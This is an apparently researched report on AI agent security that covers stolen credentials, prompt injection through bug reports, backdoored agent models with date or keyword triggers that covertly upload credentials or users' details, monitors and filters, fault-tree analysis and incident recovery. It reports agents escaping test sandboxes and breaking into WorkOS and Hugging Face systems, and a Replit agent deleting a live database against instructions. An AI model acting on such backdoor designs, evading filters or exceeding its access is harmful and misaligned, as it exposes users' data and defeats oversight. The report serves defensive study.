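This attack required a lot of access. Someone who controls the user's messaging account and an agent with full access to the computer can already do serious damage without copying a token. Okta's researchers also found that such attacks take patience. A single demonstration doesn't show how often they would succeed. The experiment does show why a model's caution is a poor substitute for limiting its access, because the agent's decision to send the screenshot depended on what it remembered, which the attacker could erase.

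A stranger may need far less access when an agent automatically reads text from the public. Claude Code GitHub Action runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a company's build system, where it can process bug reports and proposed changes. Microsoft (2026) found that text in a bug report could lead the agent to expose the API key it ran on, and possibly other credentials. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked the same protection. Microsoft disclosed the flaw in June as a research finding, not a real theft, and Anthropic has fixed it.

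### The part that AI played

An AI company or product appears in most of these cases, but agents played very different roles in them.

| Case | Where the attacker got the credential | Role of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Supplier's store | None reported; ordinary theft from a company that sells an AI product |
| Vercel | Employee's connected AI tool | None reported; ordinary theft that began at an AI company |
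| METR, March 2026 | Exposed agent application | Victim: it revealed its own key |
| Microsoft's five-minute case | Public code | Attacker |
| Amazon's findings | Exposed AI applications and gateways | Attacker |
| ConnectWise | Unknown | Attacker, possibly with ordinary scripts |
| Okta's experiment | The agent | Victim, in a test |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | The agent's build system | Victim, in a test |

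The METR incident is therefore the only real theft described here in which an agent disclosed a secret, and a missing login check made it possible. When agents were the attackers, they did work that a person with the same credential could have done, but faster and against more targets. Google's researchers still describe the use of these tools as unsophisticated but effective.

An agent can also break in without a criminal directing it. In November, WorkOS, which provides login services to software developers, confirmed that an agent had taken customer data from one of its internal sales tools. A security researcher had been using ARTEX to run a benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. The sales tool was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential intended only for developers' own machines. WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the bulk download. Help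 Net Security notes that the company was fortunate that the researcher came forward and deleted the data, since a criminal would have had no reason to do either.

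## How poisoning and token compromise combine

An attacker can combine model poisoning with credential theft, although Salesloft, Vercel and METR all lost credentials without anyone poisoning a model. At the example company, a poisoned model could send the company's credentials to an outsider. Someone who stole a supplier's credentials could alter the model or software that the company downloads. A poisoned agent could also misuse its own repository access token, without anyone stealing the token.

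### A poisoned model that gives secrets away

Pallakonda and colleagues designed the hidden tool call in their SilentCall experiments to steal credentials. The poisoned agent works normally until the date in its prompt reaches a chosen year. From then on, it answers each request with the correct tool call and adds a second call that uploads the user's credentials. The attacker does not have to send the agent anything, and a company that tests the model before that year will probably see nothing wrong.

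The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations about software tasks and made two versions of each. One had an earlier year and the original tool calls, and the other had the chosen year and the extra upload. The assistant's reply was the same in both and never mentioned the upload, which was enough to teach the models not to mention it. Poisoned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made the hidden call on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests and, at the standard test setting, never mentioned it. When shown the same call and its result, the original models mentioned the upload more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers counted the calls that the models produced and did not attack a real system.

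Three of the four detection methods tested worked. The most practical is a monitor that checks each tool call before the harness runs it. A small classifier flags suspicious calls, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies the most serious ones. The monitor caught every hidden call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate calls, which would mean about 173 false alarms a day if the example company's agent made 10,000 calls. But all the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the test gives little idea of how the monitor would handle others.

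A defender who has the weights can instead raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. At the highest temperature tested, the poisoned models made the hidden call on 2 to 4 per cent of ordinary requests, while a model trained only on the clean conversations never did. The researchers recognised the call because they had written it, but a real defender would need another way to spot it. The third working method compares how much the suspect model and a clean one have each changed from the model they were both trained from, but the defender must first train the clean one in the same way. Only the safety and accuracy benchmarks failed to detect the poisoning.

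In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoor called Back-Reveal, which leaks what an agent remembers about its user. The trigger is one to five ordinary words from a field such as live streaming or dementia care. When a question contains these words, the agent looks up the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request. The server can return a relevant article, worded so that the agent asks the user for details the attacker still lacks.

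Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each trigger. The backdoor activated on 94 to 99 per cent of triggered questions. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary questions. The models' scores on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1 per cent.

Zhang and Pei then tested two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which look for malicious instructions in search results. Between 81 and 87 per cent of the attacker's carefully worded replies got past both the search tool's ranking step and a filter. The filters did not inspect outgoing requests, so they could not have stopped the theft itself. They recommend limiting where the agent can send requests, inspecting the contents of those requests, and separating the tool that reads private memory from the one that contacts outside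 servers, but they did not test these measures. A monitor like the one for SilentCall might help, but a request disguised as a search is probably harder to recognise than an upload of credentials.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes another agent with covert data theft built into its weights.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an August 2026 preprint by Satoshi Matsuoka of Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, lists five conditions that this kind of theft requires. The agent must have access to a secret, the trigger must activate the backdoor, the agent must have authority to act, there must be a path out of the network, and the attacker must be able to read what arrives. Removing any one condition prevents the theft. A credential broker removes the first condition for access tokens and API keys, but it does not help against Back-Reveal,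 which takes personal details that the agent needs for its work.

### Stolen credentials that change what agents run

An attacker with the right access token can replace a model without contributing to its training data. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,600 working Hugging Face access tokens in public code. Hundreds had write permission, and some would have let an attacker change the files of well-known models, including Meta's Llama 2. Lasso did not report that anyone had done so.

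In 2026, attackers twice used stolen credentials to alter the model gateway LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the first attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system installed it automatically, which let the attackers steal the access tokens that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Five days later, they used these tokens to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched victims' machines for more credentials.

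PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the time as only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer time fits the download count better, because people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installations, even if every one fetched a malicious version.

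The security company Hudson Rock later obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, counted almost 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset but stressed that its count measured exposure, not confirmed breaches.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process and adopted a PyPI system that replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. This would have made the March theft much harder, but it did not help when attackers took over the release process itself. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that on 21 October the attackers used one engineer's GitHub account to change the process and start a release, a second engineer's account to approve it, and a third's to delete the records.

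Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that LiteLLM accidentally published a file in May containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. LiteLLM discovered this two days after the attack, having first suspected that the attackers had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. It had believed that they found its engineers' access tokens in the logs of its internal deployment. It had noticed that Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub access token in a response, which LiteLLM may then log.

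Users downloaded this malicious version about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing a new release. A three-day delay would have avoided the malicious packages in both attacks, since each was gone from the registry within hours. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless developers make an exception for them.

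Someone who steals an access token can also change an agent's instructions. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add a destructive instruction to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. According to Matsuoka, Amazon found that the malicious code did not run because it contained a syntax error.

None of these accounts describes altered weights, but an intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how an attacker might get close to altering them. OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Matsuoka reports that an agent obtained access tokens with write permission for some of Hugging Face's source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its public models, datasets or packages. Thieves may also have little reason to alter a model's weights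 if they can alter a package, because malicious code is easier to make reliable than a backdoor in a model.

### A poisoned agent that uses its own access

A poisoned agent can do harm without sending anything to the attacker. If the example company's agent had a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, but with a different payload, it could use its own valid access token to weaken the login code.

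Replacing the access token afterwards would not help, because the harness would give the new one to the same poisoned agent. Limiting outgoing traffic would not help either, because the change goes to the company's own repository. In an ordinary confused-deputy attack, the attacker must get an instruction to the agent, but here the model learned the behaviour in training, and something as harmless as a date can trigger it.

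In a related attack in August 2025, malware in Nx, a package for software developers, tried to make unpoisoned coding agents on victims' computers search for sensitive files. Matsuoka cites the attack as evidence that a clean model does not make an agent safe if other programs on the machine can use the agent's access.

### The three routes as a graph

The company can combine these attacks into a graph that shows which steps they share. Suppose it most wants to prevent one outcome: a weakened login check reaches its customers and stays there long enough for an attacker to use it. Seven conditions matter:

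| Condition | What it means at the company |
|---|---|
| Implant ($I$) | The agent runs on a poisoned model |
| Trigger ($T$) | The trigger appears in the agent's prompt |
| Leak ($L$) | The agent can send out a credential that works elsewhere |
| Authority ($A$) | The harness lets the agent change the login code |
| Supplier ($S$) | The company installs a package that a thief has altered |
| Reachable target ($W$) | A change to the login code can go live without effective independent approval |
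| Failed recovery ($U$) | The company does not find and undo the change in time |

The routes through the graph are:

- **Leak:** implant → trigger → leak → reachable target → failed recovery
- **Misuse:** implant → trigger → authority → reachable target → failed recovery
- **Supplier:** altered package → reachable target → failed recovery

On the supplier route, the package steals the repository access token from the harness and uses it to change the code. If the thief alters a model instead, the company then has an implant, and the attack continues as a leak or as misuse.

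With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", the harmful outcome $H$ requires

$$H=W\wedge U\wedge\big[\,S\vee\big(I\wedge T\wedge(L\vee A)\big)\big]$$

### The smallest sets of controls that close every route

A cut set is a set of conditions such that preventing all of them closes every route. It is minimal if leaving out any one condition would reopen a route.

Every route needs a reachable target and a failed recovery, so preventing either is enough. If the company can guarantee neither, it has to keep out altered packages, because the supplier route has no other step. It must also stop a poisoned model from doing harm. It can do this by preventing the implant, by preventing the trigger, or by preventing both the leak and the agent's authority over the login code. This gives five minimal cut sets:

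$$\{W\},\quad \{U\},\quad \{S,I\},\quad \{S,T\},\quad \{S,L,A\}$$

Some of these defenses are more realistic than others. Preventing the implant would require proving that the model has no backdoor, which nobody can do for a large model. Preventing the trigger is no easier when it could be a date or a few ordinary words. The company can enforce $\{S,L,A\}$ with ordinary software by pinning its packages to checked versions, keeping credentials in a broker and denying the agent access to the login code. The last measure also prevents the agent from repairing that code.

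Independent approval, which removes $W$, is probably the best single control. It fails if the reviewer misses the weakness or if the attacker approves the change with another stolen account, as happened at LiteLLM. Recovery is less useful here because restoring the old code does not bring back data the attacker has already taken. Matsuoka notes that recovery limits the eventual damage but does not undo the first harmful action.

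The cut sets also depend on which routes the company has thought of. Prompt injection can make an agent leak a credential or change the login code without an implant or a backdoor trigger. With prompt injection added to the graph, $\{S,I\}$ and $\{S,T\}$ no longer close every route. The other three still do, because they limit what can happen regardless of why the agent misbehaves.

Matsuoka applies the same method to a much larger attack, which he names "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own leaders. In this scenario, many organisations' agents carry the same dormant instruction, and a later message triggers it, causing them to destroy data. The instruction can reach them through a poisoned release, through memory that an attacker changes later, or from other agents. All these routes depend on the same six conditions, and preventing any one of them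 stops the attack.

Otherwise, defenders must block a combination of routes. They can stop the spread between agents along with either the mass delivery of triggers or both poisoned releases and later changes to memory. Scanning released models is not enough, because an attacker can still plant the instruction in memory. Matsuoka acknowledges that the mathematics is standard, but it makes gaps like this easier to see.

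### A calculation with invented probabilities

Suppose the company estimates the chance of each condition over a year as follows. These numbers are invented to show the method.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Altered package ($S$) | 5% |
| Implant ($I$) | 2% |
| Trigger ($T$) | 50% |
| Leak ($L$) | 20% |
| Authority ($A$) | 50% |
| Reachable target ($W$) | 20% |
| Failed recovery ($U$) | 50% |

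If the conditions are independent, the chance that a poisoned agent can either leak a working credential or change the login code is $1-0.8\times0.5=0.6$. The chance of a poisoned model getting that far is

$$0.02\times0.5\times0.6=0.006$$

The chance that either the poisoned model or an altered package gives the attacker an opening is $1-0.95\times0.994\approx0.056$. The attack then also needs a reachable target and a failed recovery:

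$$P(H)\approx0.056\times0.2\times0.5\approx0.0056$$

The total risk is about one in 180 each year. Most of it comes from altered packages, and guaranteeing a clean model would reduce the total by only about a tenth. A company with different numbers could reach the opposite conclusion.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because the same stolen credentials might let an attacker approve a change and delete the records needed to find it. If approval and recovery fail independently, the chance that both fail is $0.2\times0.5=10$ per cent. If recovery fails every time approval does, that chance rises to 20 per cent, although neither individual probability has changed, and the total risk doubles to about 1.1 per cent.

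Assuming that safeguards fail independently understates the risk that they all fail, and the error grows with the number of safeguards. Suppose each of three engineers has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing an access token in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing all three tokens is one in a million. If all three tokens are in the same log, as LiteLLM believes its engineers' tokens were, one theft can expose them all, and the chance may be close to one in a hundred.

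Compromises at different companies can also have a common cause. If 1,000 companies use the same model and it has a 2 per cent chance of being poisoned, the expected number running a poisoned model is 20, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

Zhang and Pei estimate that Back-Reveal would take about 7.8 of the ten details in a user's profile over five turns of conversation. They measured how often the trigger worked and how often the attacker's replies got through, then combined these rates as if each turn were independent and the user always cooperated. They describe the result as an upper bound. Their estimate falls to about 2.6 if there is only a 50 per cent chance per turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains in the conversation.

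Agents that exchange messages or share memory create another form of dependence, because one compromised agent can compromise others. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups, one well connected and the other more isolated:

| Source of the compromise | New connected agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One connected agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

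Within either group alone, each compromised agent produces fewer than one new case, so the attack would die out. But the groups also compromise each other. The long-run growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of this table of numbers:

$$\frac{1.20+\sqrt{0.97}}{2}\approx1.092$$

The number of new cases therefore tends to grow by about 9 per cent each round of spread. In the same example, isolating messages, protecting stored instructions and removing compromised agents sooner together reduce the growth factor to 0.381, and the attack dies out. Real agents would not behave so regularly, but a company that tested each group separately could miss the problem.

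### What separate experiments can prove

Matsuoka also sets out a rule for combining evidence. Separate demonstrations of every step in an attack show that each step is possible, but not that the whole attack works or has happened. The same applies to real incidents that each cover only part of the attack. Researchers also can't multiply success rates from different experiments to estimate how often the whole attack would succeed, because earlier steps may make later ones work better or worse.

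For example, the 250-document study and Back-Reveal together do not show that 250 web pages could make a model leak its users' details, because in Back-Reveal, Zhang and Pei controlled all the fine-tuning data and used ten times as many examples for each trigger.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public incident that followed the whole path from a dormant instruction to destruction across many agents. He also found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. The preprint has a single author, contains no new experiments, and draws only on public sources. Backdoors are also hard to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for ordinary malware.

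Matsuoka's scenario is also unusually demanding, and a smaller attack could combine poisoning and stolen credentials without destroying anything. The October attack on LiteLLM, which came after his review, began with an exposed key and led to an altered package and then a new set of stolen credentials. But it used ordinary malware, so it is not an example of either thing he looked for and did not find.

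## In what respects these threats differ from conventional ones

The October attack on LiteLLM relied on malware and stolen credentials, which security engineers have dealt with for decades. A backdoor in a model's weights has fewer obvious precedents. Comparing both threats with an ordinary software flaw, such as SQL injection in the example company's website, helps show how new each one is.

### Three problems at one company

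| | Ordinary software flaw | Poisoned model | Stolen access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the fault? | In particular lines of code | Spread across the weights | Nowhere in the service's code; the wrong person holds a valid credential |
| Can inspection find it? | Often, though reviewers can miss a flaw for years | Not reliably | No, because a copied token is identical to the original |
| Can a test rule it out? | Yes for a known flaw, no for unknown ones | Not while the trigger is unknown | A test can show that a token no longer works, but not that nobody copied it |
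| What repairs it? | A change to the code | Clean weights, from an earlier version, new training or another model | Revoking the token and undoing what the thief did |
| How fast is the repair? | Hours to months, depending on who writes and installs the patch | Under an hour for a small fine-tuning run, far longer for pretraining | Minutes for many OAuth tokens, often longer for API keys |
| What evidence does an attack leave? | Often strange inputs or errors in a log | An ordinary prompt followed by a harmful but valid request | Valid requests, perhaps from an unfamiliar address |

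Conventional software flaws are not always as simple as the first column suggests. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code. It let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory without leaving a trace in ordinary logs. When engineers installed the patch in April 2014, they also had to replace their servers' private keys, because they could not tell which ones had leaked. But once someone had found Heartbleed, engineers could point to the missing check in the code and test whether a particular server still had the flaw.

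A company with a poisoned model has no such test unless it knows the trigger. For some conventional programs, engineers can even prove mathematically that certain faults are absent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, notes that avionics and cryptography have long used such proofs, but that their cost has mostly limited them to uses where regulations require them. Researchers have not yet extended the method to today's large models.

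Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model, even a clean one, has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can bring it out. Testing therefore cannot guarantee that an unpoisoned model will behave well either. Part of the difference from conventional software comes from relying on any language model, poisoned or not. Poisoning adds a behaviour that an attacker chose and knows how to activate.

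The attacker who plants a backdoor in a model may not be the only one who can activate it. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka points out that someone else could discover the trigger or obtain it from the attacker. In this respect a backdoor resembles an ordinary flaw, which anyone who finds it can exploit.

When an access token is stolen, the repository's software may have no flaw to repair, because it is supposed to accept valid tokens. According to Help Net Security, a valid credential produces a valid sign-in, which does not trigger alarms designed to catch repeated failed logins. An agent may make the thief harder to notice. If a conventional program makes the same three requests every night, a fourth stands out. The company's coding agent may make hundreds of different requests in a day, so a thief's requests are more likely to look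 normal. This difference affects how easily the company notices the theft, but the theft itself works the same way.

The repair times in the table can also be misleading. Revoking a token is the fastest repair, but it can still come too late, as in the five-minute case that Microsoft reported. The company could replace a poisoned model in an afternoon by connecting its harness to another one, but it would take much longer to establish that the new model was any safer.

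### Where the security frameworks put the two attacks

Four widely used frameworks try to organise threats of this kind. The first is the NIST taxonomy, whose 2025 edition is listed in the OECD (2026) catalogue of AI policies. The second comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced its list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The third is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US research organisation. The fourth is *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2023 with its US counterpart and agencies from other countries. It covers AI systems in general, including agents.

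| Framework | Poisoned data or weights | Stolen or misused credentials |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Classes for poisoned data and backdoors; tampering with a model counts as a supply-chain attack | No class |
| OWASP list for agents | Part of the entry on supply chains; poisoned memory has a separate entry | An entry of its own, on abuse of identity and privilege |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques of their own | Techniques such as using valid accounts, adapted from MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks |
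| NCSC and partners | An example of an attack on machine learning | Covered by general advice on access controls and infrastructure |

The terminology differs too. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model itself, and use "data poisoning" when the attacker controls only some of the training data.

The NIST taxonomy leaves out credential theft because it covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data. The omission is little evidence of how serious credential theft is. The nearest class in the taxonomy is for prompt injections that make a model leak information from a system it can access. Vassilev and colleagues write that "AI is software" and inherits many of the software supply chain's weaknesses.

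They treat poisoning as a new threat because organisations can often audit open-source software for vulnerabilities but may not be able to audit a model's weights in the same way. They argue that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that detecting a poisoned model requires new methods. Until those methods exist, they recommend designing applications on the assumption that the model is untrusted, and cite the NCSC for this advice. David C of the NCSC reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection.

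OWASP treats credentials differently from the NIST taxonomy. Its list for applications built on language models has an entry for data and model poisoning but none for stolen credentials. Its separate list for agents has an entry for credentials and includes poisoned models in the entry on supply chains, according to a summary by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft summarises the credentials entry as the exploitation of delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles. The list for agents thus supports the claim that agents create new ways to misuse authority, which is narrower than the claim that stealing a token is new.

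Sotiropoulos and colleagues go much further, writing that the nature of security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions. One of their own examples weakens this claim. They present the 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant as tool misuse, but the attacker got in with an access token whose permissions were too broad. An investigator could just as well have classified it as a credential or supply-chain attack.

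The Frontier Model Forum also calls agent security a new class of problem. In its view, the model and harness can fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security did not anticipate, but conventional controls suit the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. Its brief also lists several established security standards that remain relevant. NIST is similarly adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems through "control overlays", and workshop slides from NIST (2026) list agents among the subjects of these overlays.

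Researchers who study agents disagree about whether poisoning belongs to their subject. Truong-Le and colleagues count backdoors among their eight classes of attack on agents. Baek and colleagues excluded studies of poisoned training data, because the same attack works on a chatbot, unless the attack involved something specific to agents, such as memory or tool use. The second approach makes sense for this comparison because backdoors come from machine learning and become more dangerous when the model has an agent's authority.

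### The compiler that hid its own backdoor

The best historical argument against novelty is a lecture that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It concerns a compiler, the program that turns source code written by people into machine code that a computer can run. Thompson described how to hide a backdoor in three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
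2. Add a second change so that, whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. Compile this version once, install it, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password. It also inserts both changes into every new version of itself that it compiles. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they have no reason to trust. The example company is in much the same position. It could read every line of its harness and not find the backdoor, which is in a file that somebody else produced.

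Defenders can, however, detect Thompson's attack with diverse double-compiling, a method David A. Wheeler described in 2005. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the process is repeatable, the final machine code should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong.

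This method does not work for a poisoned model. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trains it. Two training runs with the same data and program usually produce different weights, because of random choices and small differences in how processors round numbers. Even a repeatable run would reproduce any backdoor that came from the data, so a matching result would only show that nobody had altered the model after training.

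Machine code is easier to understand than a model's weights. In 2024, an engineer investigating slow logins found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. The attacker had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer and had hidden the malicious code in test files. Within days, other researchers had taken the machine code apart and worked out much of what it did, which nobody can yet do with a large model's weights.

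Companies that use conventional software benefit from checks that other people make. Few ever check a compiler or take machine code apart themselves, and most trust the publisher, as they do when they download a model. But one engineer's discovery of the backdoor in XZ Utils protected everyone who used it. Even a well-funded expert cannot reliably do the equivalent check on model weights.

Model poisoning also differs from conventional backdoors in who can carry it out. Thompson's attacker needed control of the compiler, and the XZ attacker needed other people's trust. Someone who poisons web pages needs neither, because an automated crawler collects the text and no maintainer approves it. But that attacker has far less control over the result, so for most attackers a poisoned model is less dependable than Thompson's backdoor, though it is currently harder to inspect.

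### Stolen tokens before agents

Token theft has a much closer precedent. In April 2022, GitHub noticed someone using a stolen Amazon key on the systems of npm, the package registry it owns. GitHub found that an attacker had obtained OAuth tokens issued to Heroku and Travis CI, two outside services that developers connect to GitHub to build and run their code. The attacker used the tokens to download private repositories from dozens of organisations, including npm. GitHub believed the Amazon key came from one of npm's repositories, and that the attacker was searching the stolen code for more secrets. Heroku later reported that the attacker had reached a database containing its customers' GitHub tokens.

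The Drift theft followed almost the same course as the Heroku theft three years earlier. Unlike Heroku, Drift sold an AI chatbot, but this made little difference to the theft.

There are two reasonable arguments that these threats are new, but both describe developments that threaten every company with a leaked key, including those that have never used an agent. Help Net Security, in an article based largely on material from GitGuardian, accepts that leaked credentials are an old problem but argues that attackers now abuse them sooner after a leak. The other argument is that the supply of leaked credentials has grown. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before.

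The other, stronger reply concerns the victim's agent. METR's agent gave its API key to a stranger who asked for it, which a conventional program holding a token does not do. Nor does a conventional program normally start using its token for a new purpose because of a sentence in a customer's complaint. Programs could misuse their authority long before language models existed, as Hardy's compiler did, but each such case depended on a particular mistake in the program's design. An agent can misuse its authority in response to many different texts, and no patch prevents every case.

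Stealing a token is a conventional attack, even when the token belongs to an agent. The difference is how easily the agent can be manipulated into disclosing or misusing it. Conventional controls outside the model still limit the damage, though researchers have tested fewer of them than their confident recommendations suggest. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 claims in the literature that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack, but only 278 of them (42 per cent) had been directly tested.

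### An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the incident as an example of a "rogue agent". The deletion required no poisoned model, injected instruction or stolen credential. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that an agent can do harm when it attempts a harmless request in a way the user did not intend.

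A harmful action is therefore weak evidence of poisoning by itself. Suppose the example company's agent weakens the login code without being asked. Let $p$ be the chance that the model was poisoned, judged before the incident, $a$ the chance that a poisoned model would do this during the year, and $b$ the chance that a clean one would. Leaving aside other attacks, the chance that the model is poisoned is now

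$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With invented values of 2 per cent for $p$, 50 per cent for $a$ and 5 per cent for $b$, the probability that the model is poisoned is about 17 per cent. This is much higher than before the incident, but a mistake by a clean model is still the more likely explanation. If a clean model would make such a mistake only once in a thousand years of use, the probability of poisoning rises to 91 per cent.

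The result depends heavily on $b$, which the company can try to estimate by running a different model in the same harness, on copies of the same tasks, and counting how often it makes unrequested changes to the login code. This test would not be conclusive, since the second model may be more careful, but it is better than assuming that any agent that misbehaves has a backdoor.

### Recovering the coding agent

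The company has to act before it knows the cause. After a conventional break-in, engineers contain the damage, then remove the cause and restore the system. The same order works for AI agent systems, but engineers have to clean more places.

The company should stop the agent and revoke its repository access token, any refresh token, its ticket-system credential, its cloud API key and any other secret that has appeared in a prompt or a saved note. The agent should not receive new credentials yet. Help Net Security recommends finding out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, to avoid an outage. That is good advice for a routine replacement, but too slow when someone may be changing the login code. The article also recommends checking for keys, accounts and permissions that an intruder created while the old credential worked.

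Once the agent's tokens have been revoked, investigators need to save the full prompts and tool calls, the repository and cloud logs, and copies of the agent's memory, tool descriptions and model files. They should store all this where the agent's old credentials could not have reached it, because an attacker may try to delete the records, as happened at LiteLLM. Revocation comes first because any delay gives a thief more time, and revoking a token does not normally erase the record of its use. Rebuilding should wait until the records are saved because it can destroy evidence.

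Matsuoka recommends rebuilding the agent's memory from records of known origin and restoring its standing instructions from a signed copy that the agent could not alter. If a skill or plugin may be malicious, the company should rebuild the environment in which it ran and replace every credential it could reach. The company should also reinstall the chat templates and the code that loads the model, since replacing the weights alone may leave the old versions in place. The ticket that seems to have started the incident should stay in quarantine so that no agent reads it again. Backups also need care, because one made after the compromise may restore the malicious note.

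If the poison was in the company's own fine-tuning data, the company can return to the model it downloaded and fine-tune it again on data it has checked. If the download itself may be poisoned, the company should switch to a different base model, because another version of the same one may contain the same backdoor. It should keep the old weights for investigators, disconnected from any tools.

Revoking the access token would not be enough if the model was poisoned. Suppose the company revokes the repository access token on Monday and issues a new one that afternoon. On Tuesday, another ticket contains the trigger. The model requests the same change to the login code, and the harness attaches the new token to the request.

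Replacing only the model would not stop a thief who still had a working credential. If the company installed a clean model but left the old cloud API key valid, the thief could use the key from another computer to copy customer data without sending the agent anything. Revoking that key would not be enough if the thief had already created another, as the attackers did in the accounts of ConnectWise's customers.

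Before the agent returns to work, someone also has to review the changes it made while it may have been compromised, because replacing the model or revoking the token doesn't remove a weakened password check from the product. The company can then issue new credentials with narrower permissions. After patching an SQL injection flaw, the company could repeat the original attack to check that it fails. It can't do the same for a poisoned model if it doesn't know the trigger, so it should require independent approval for changes to the login code even if the replacement model appears to work normally.
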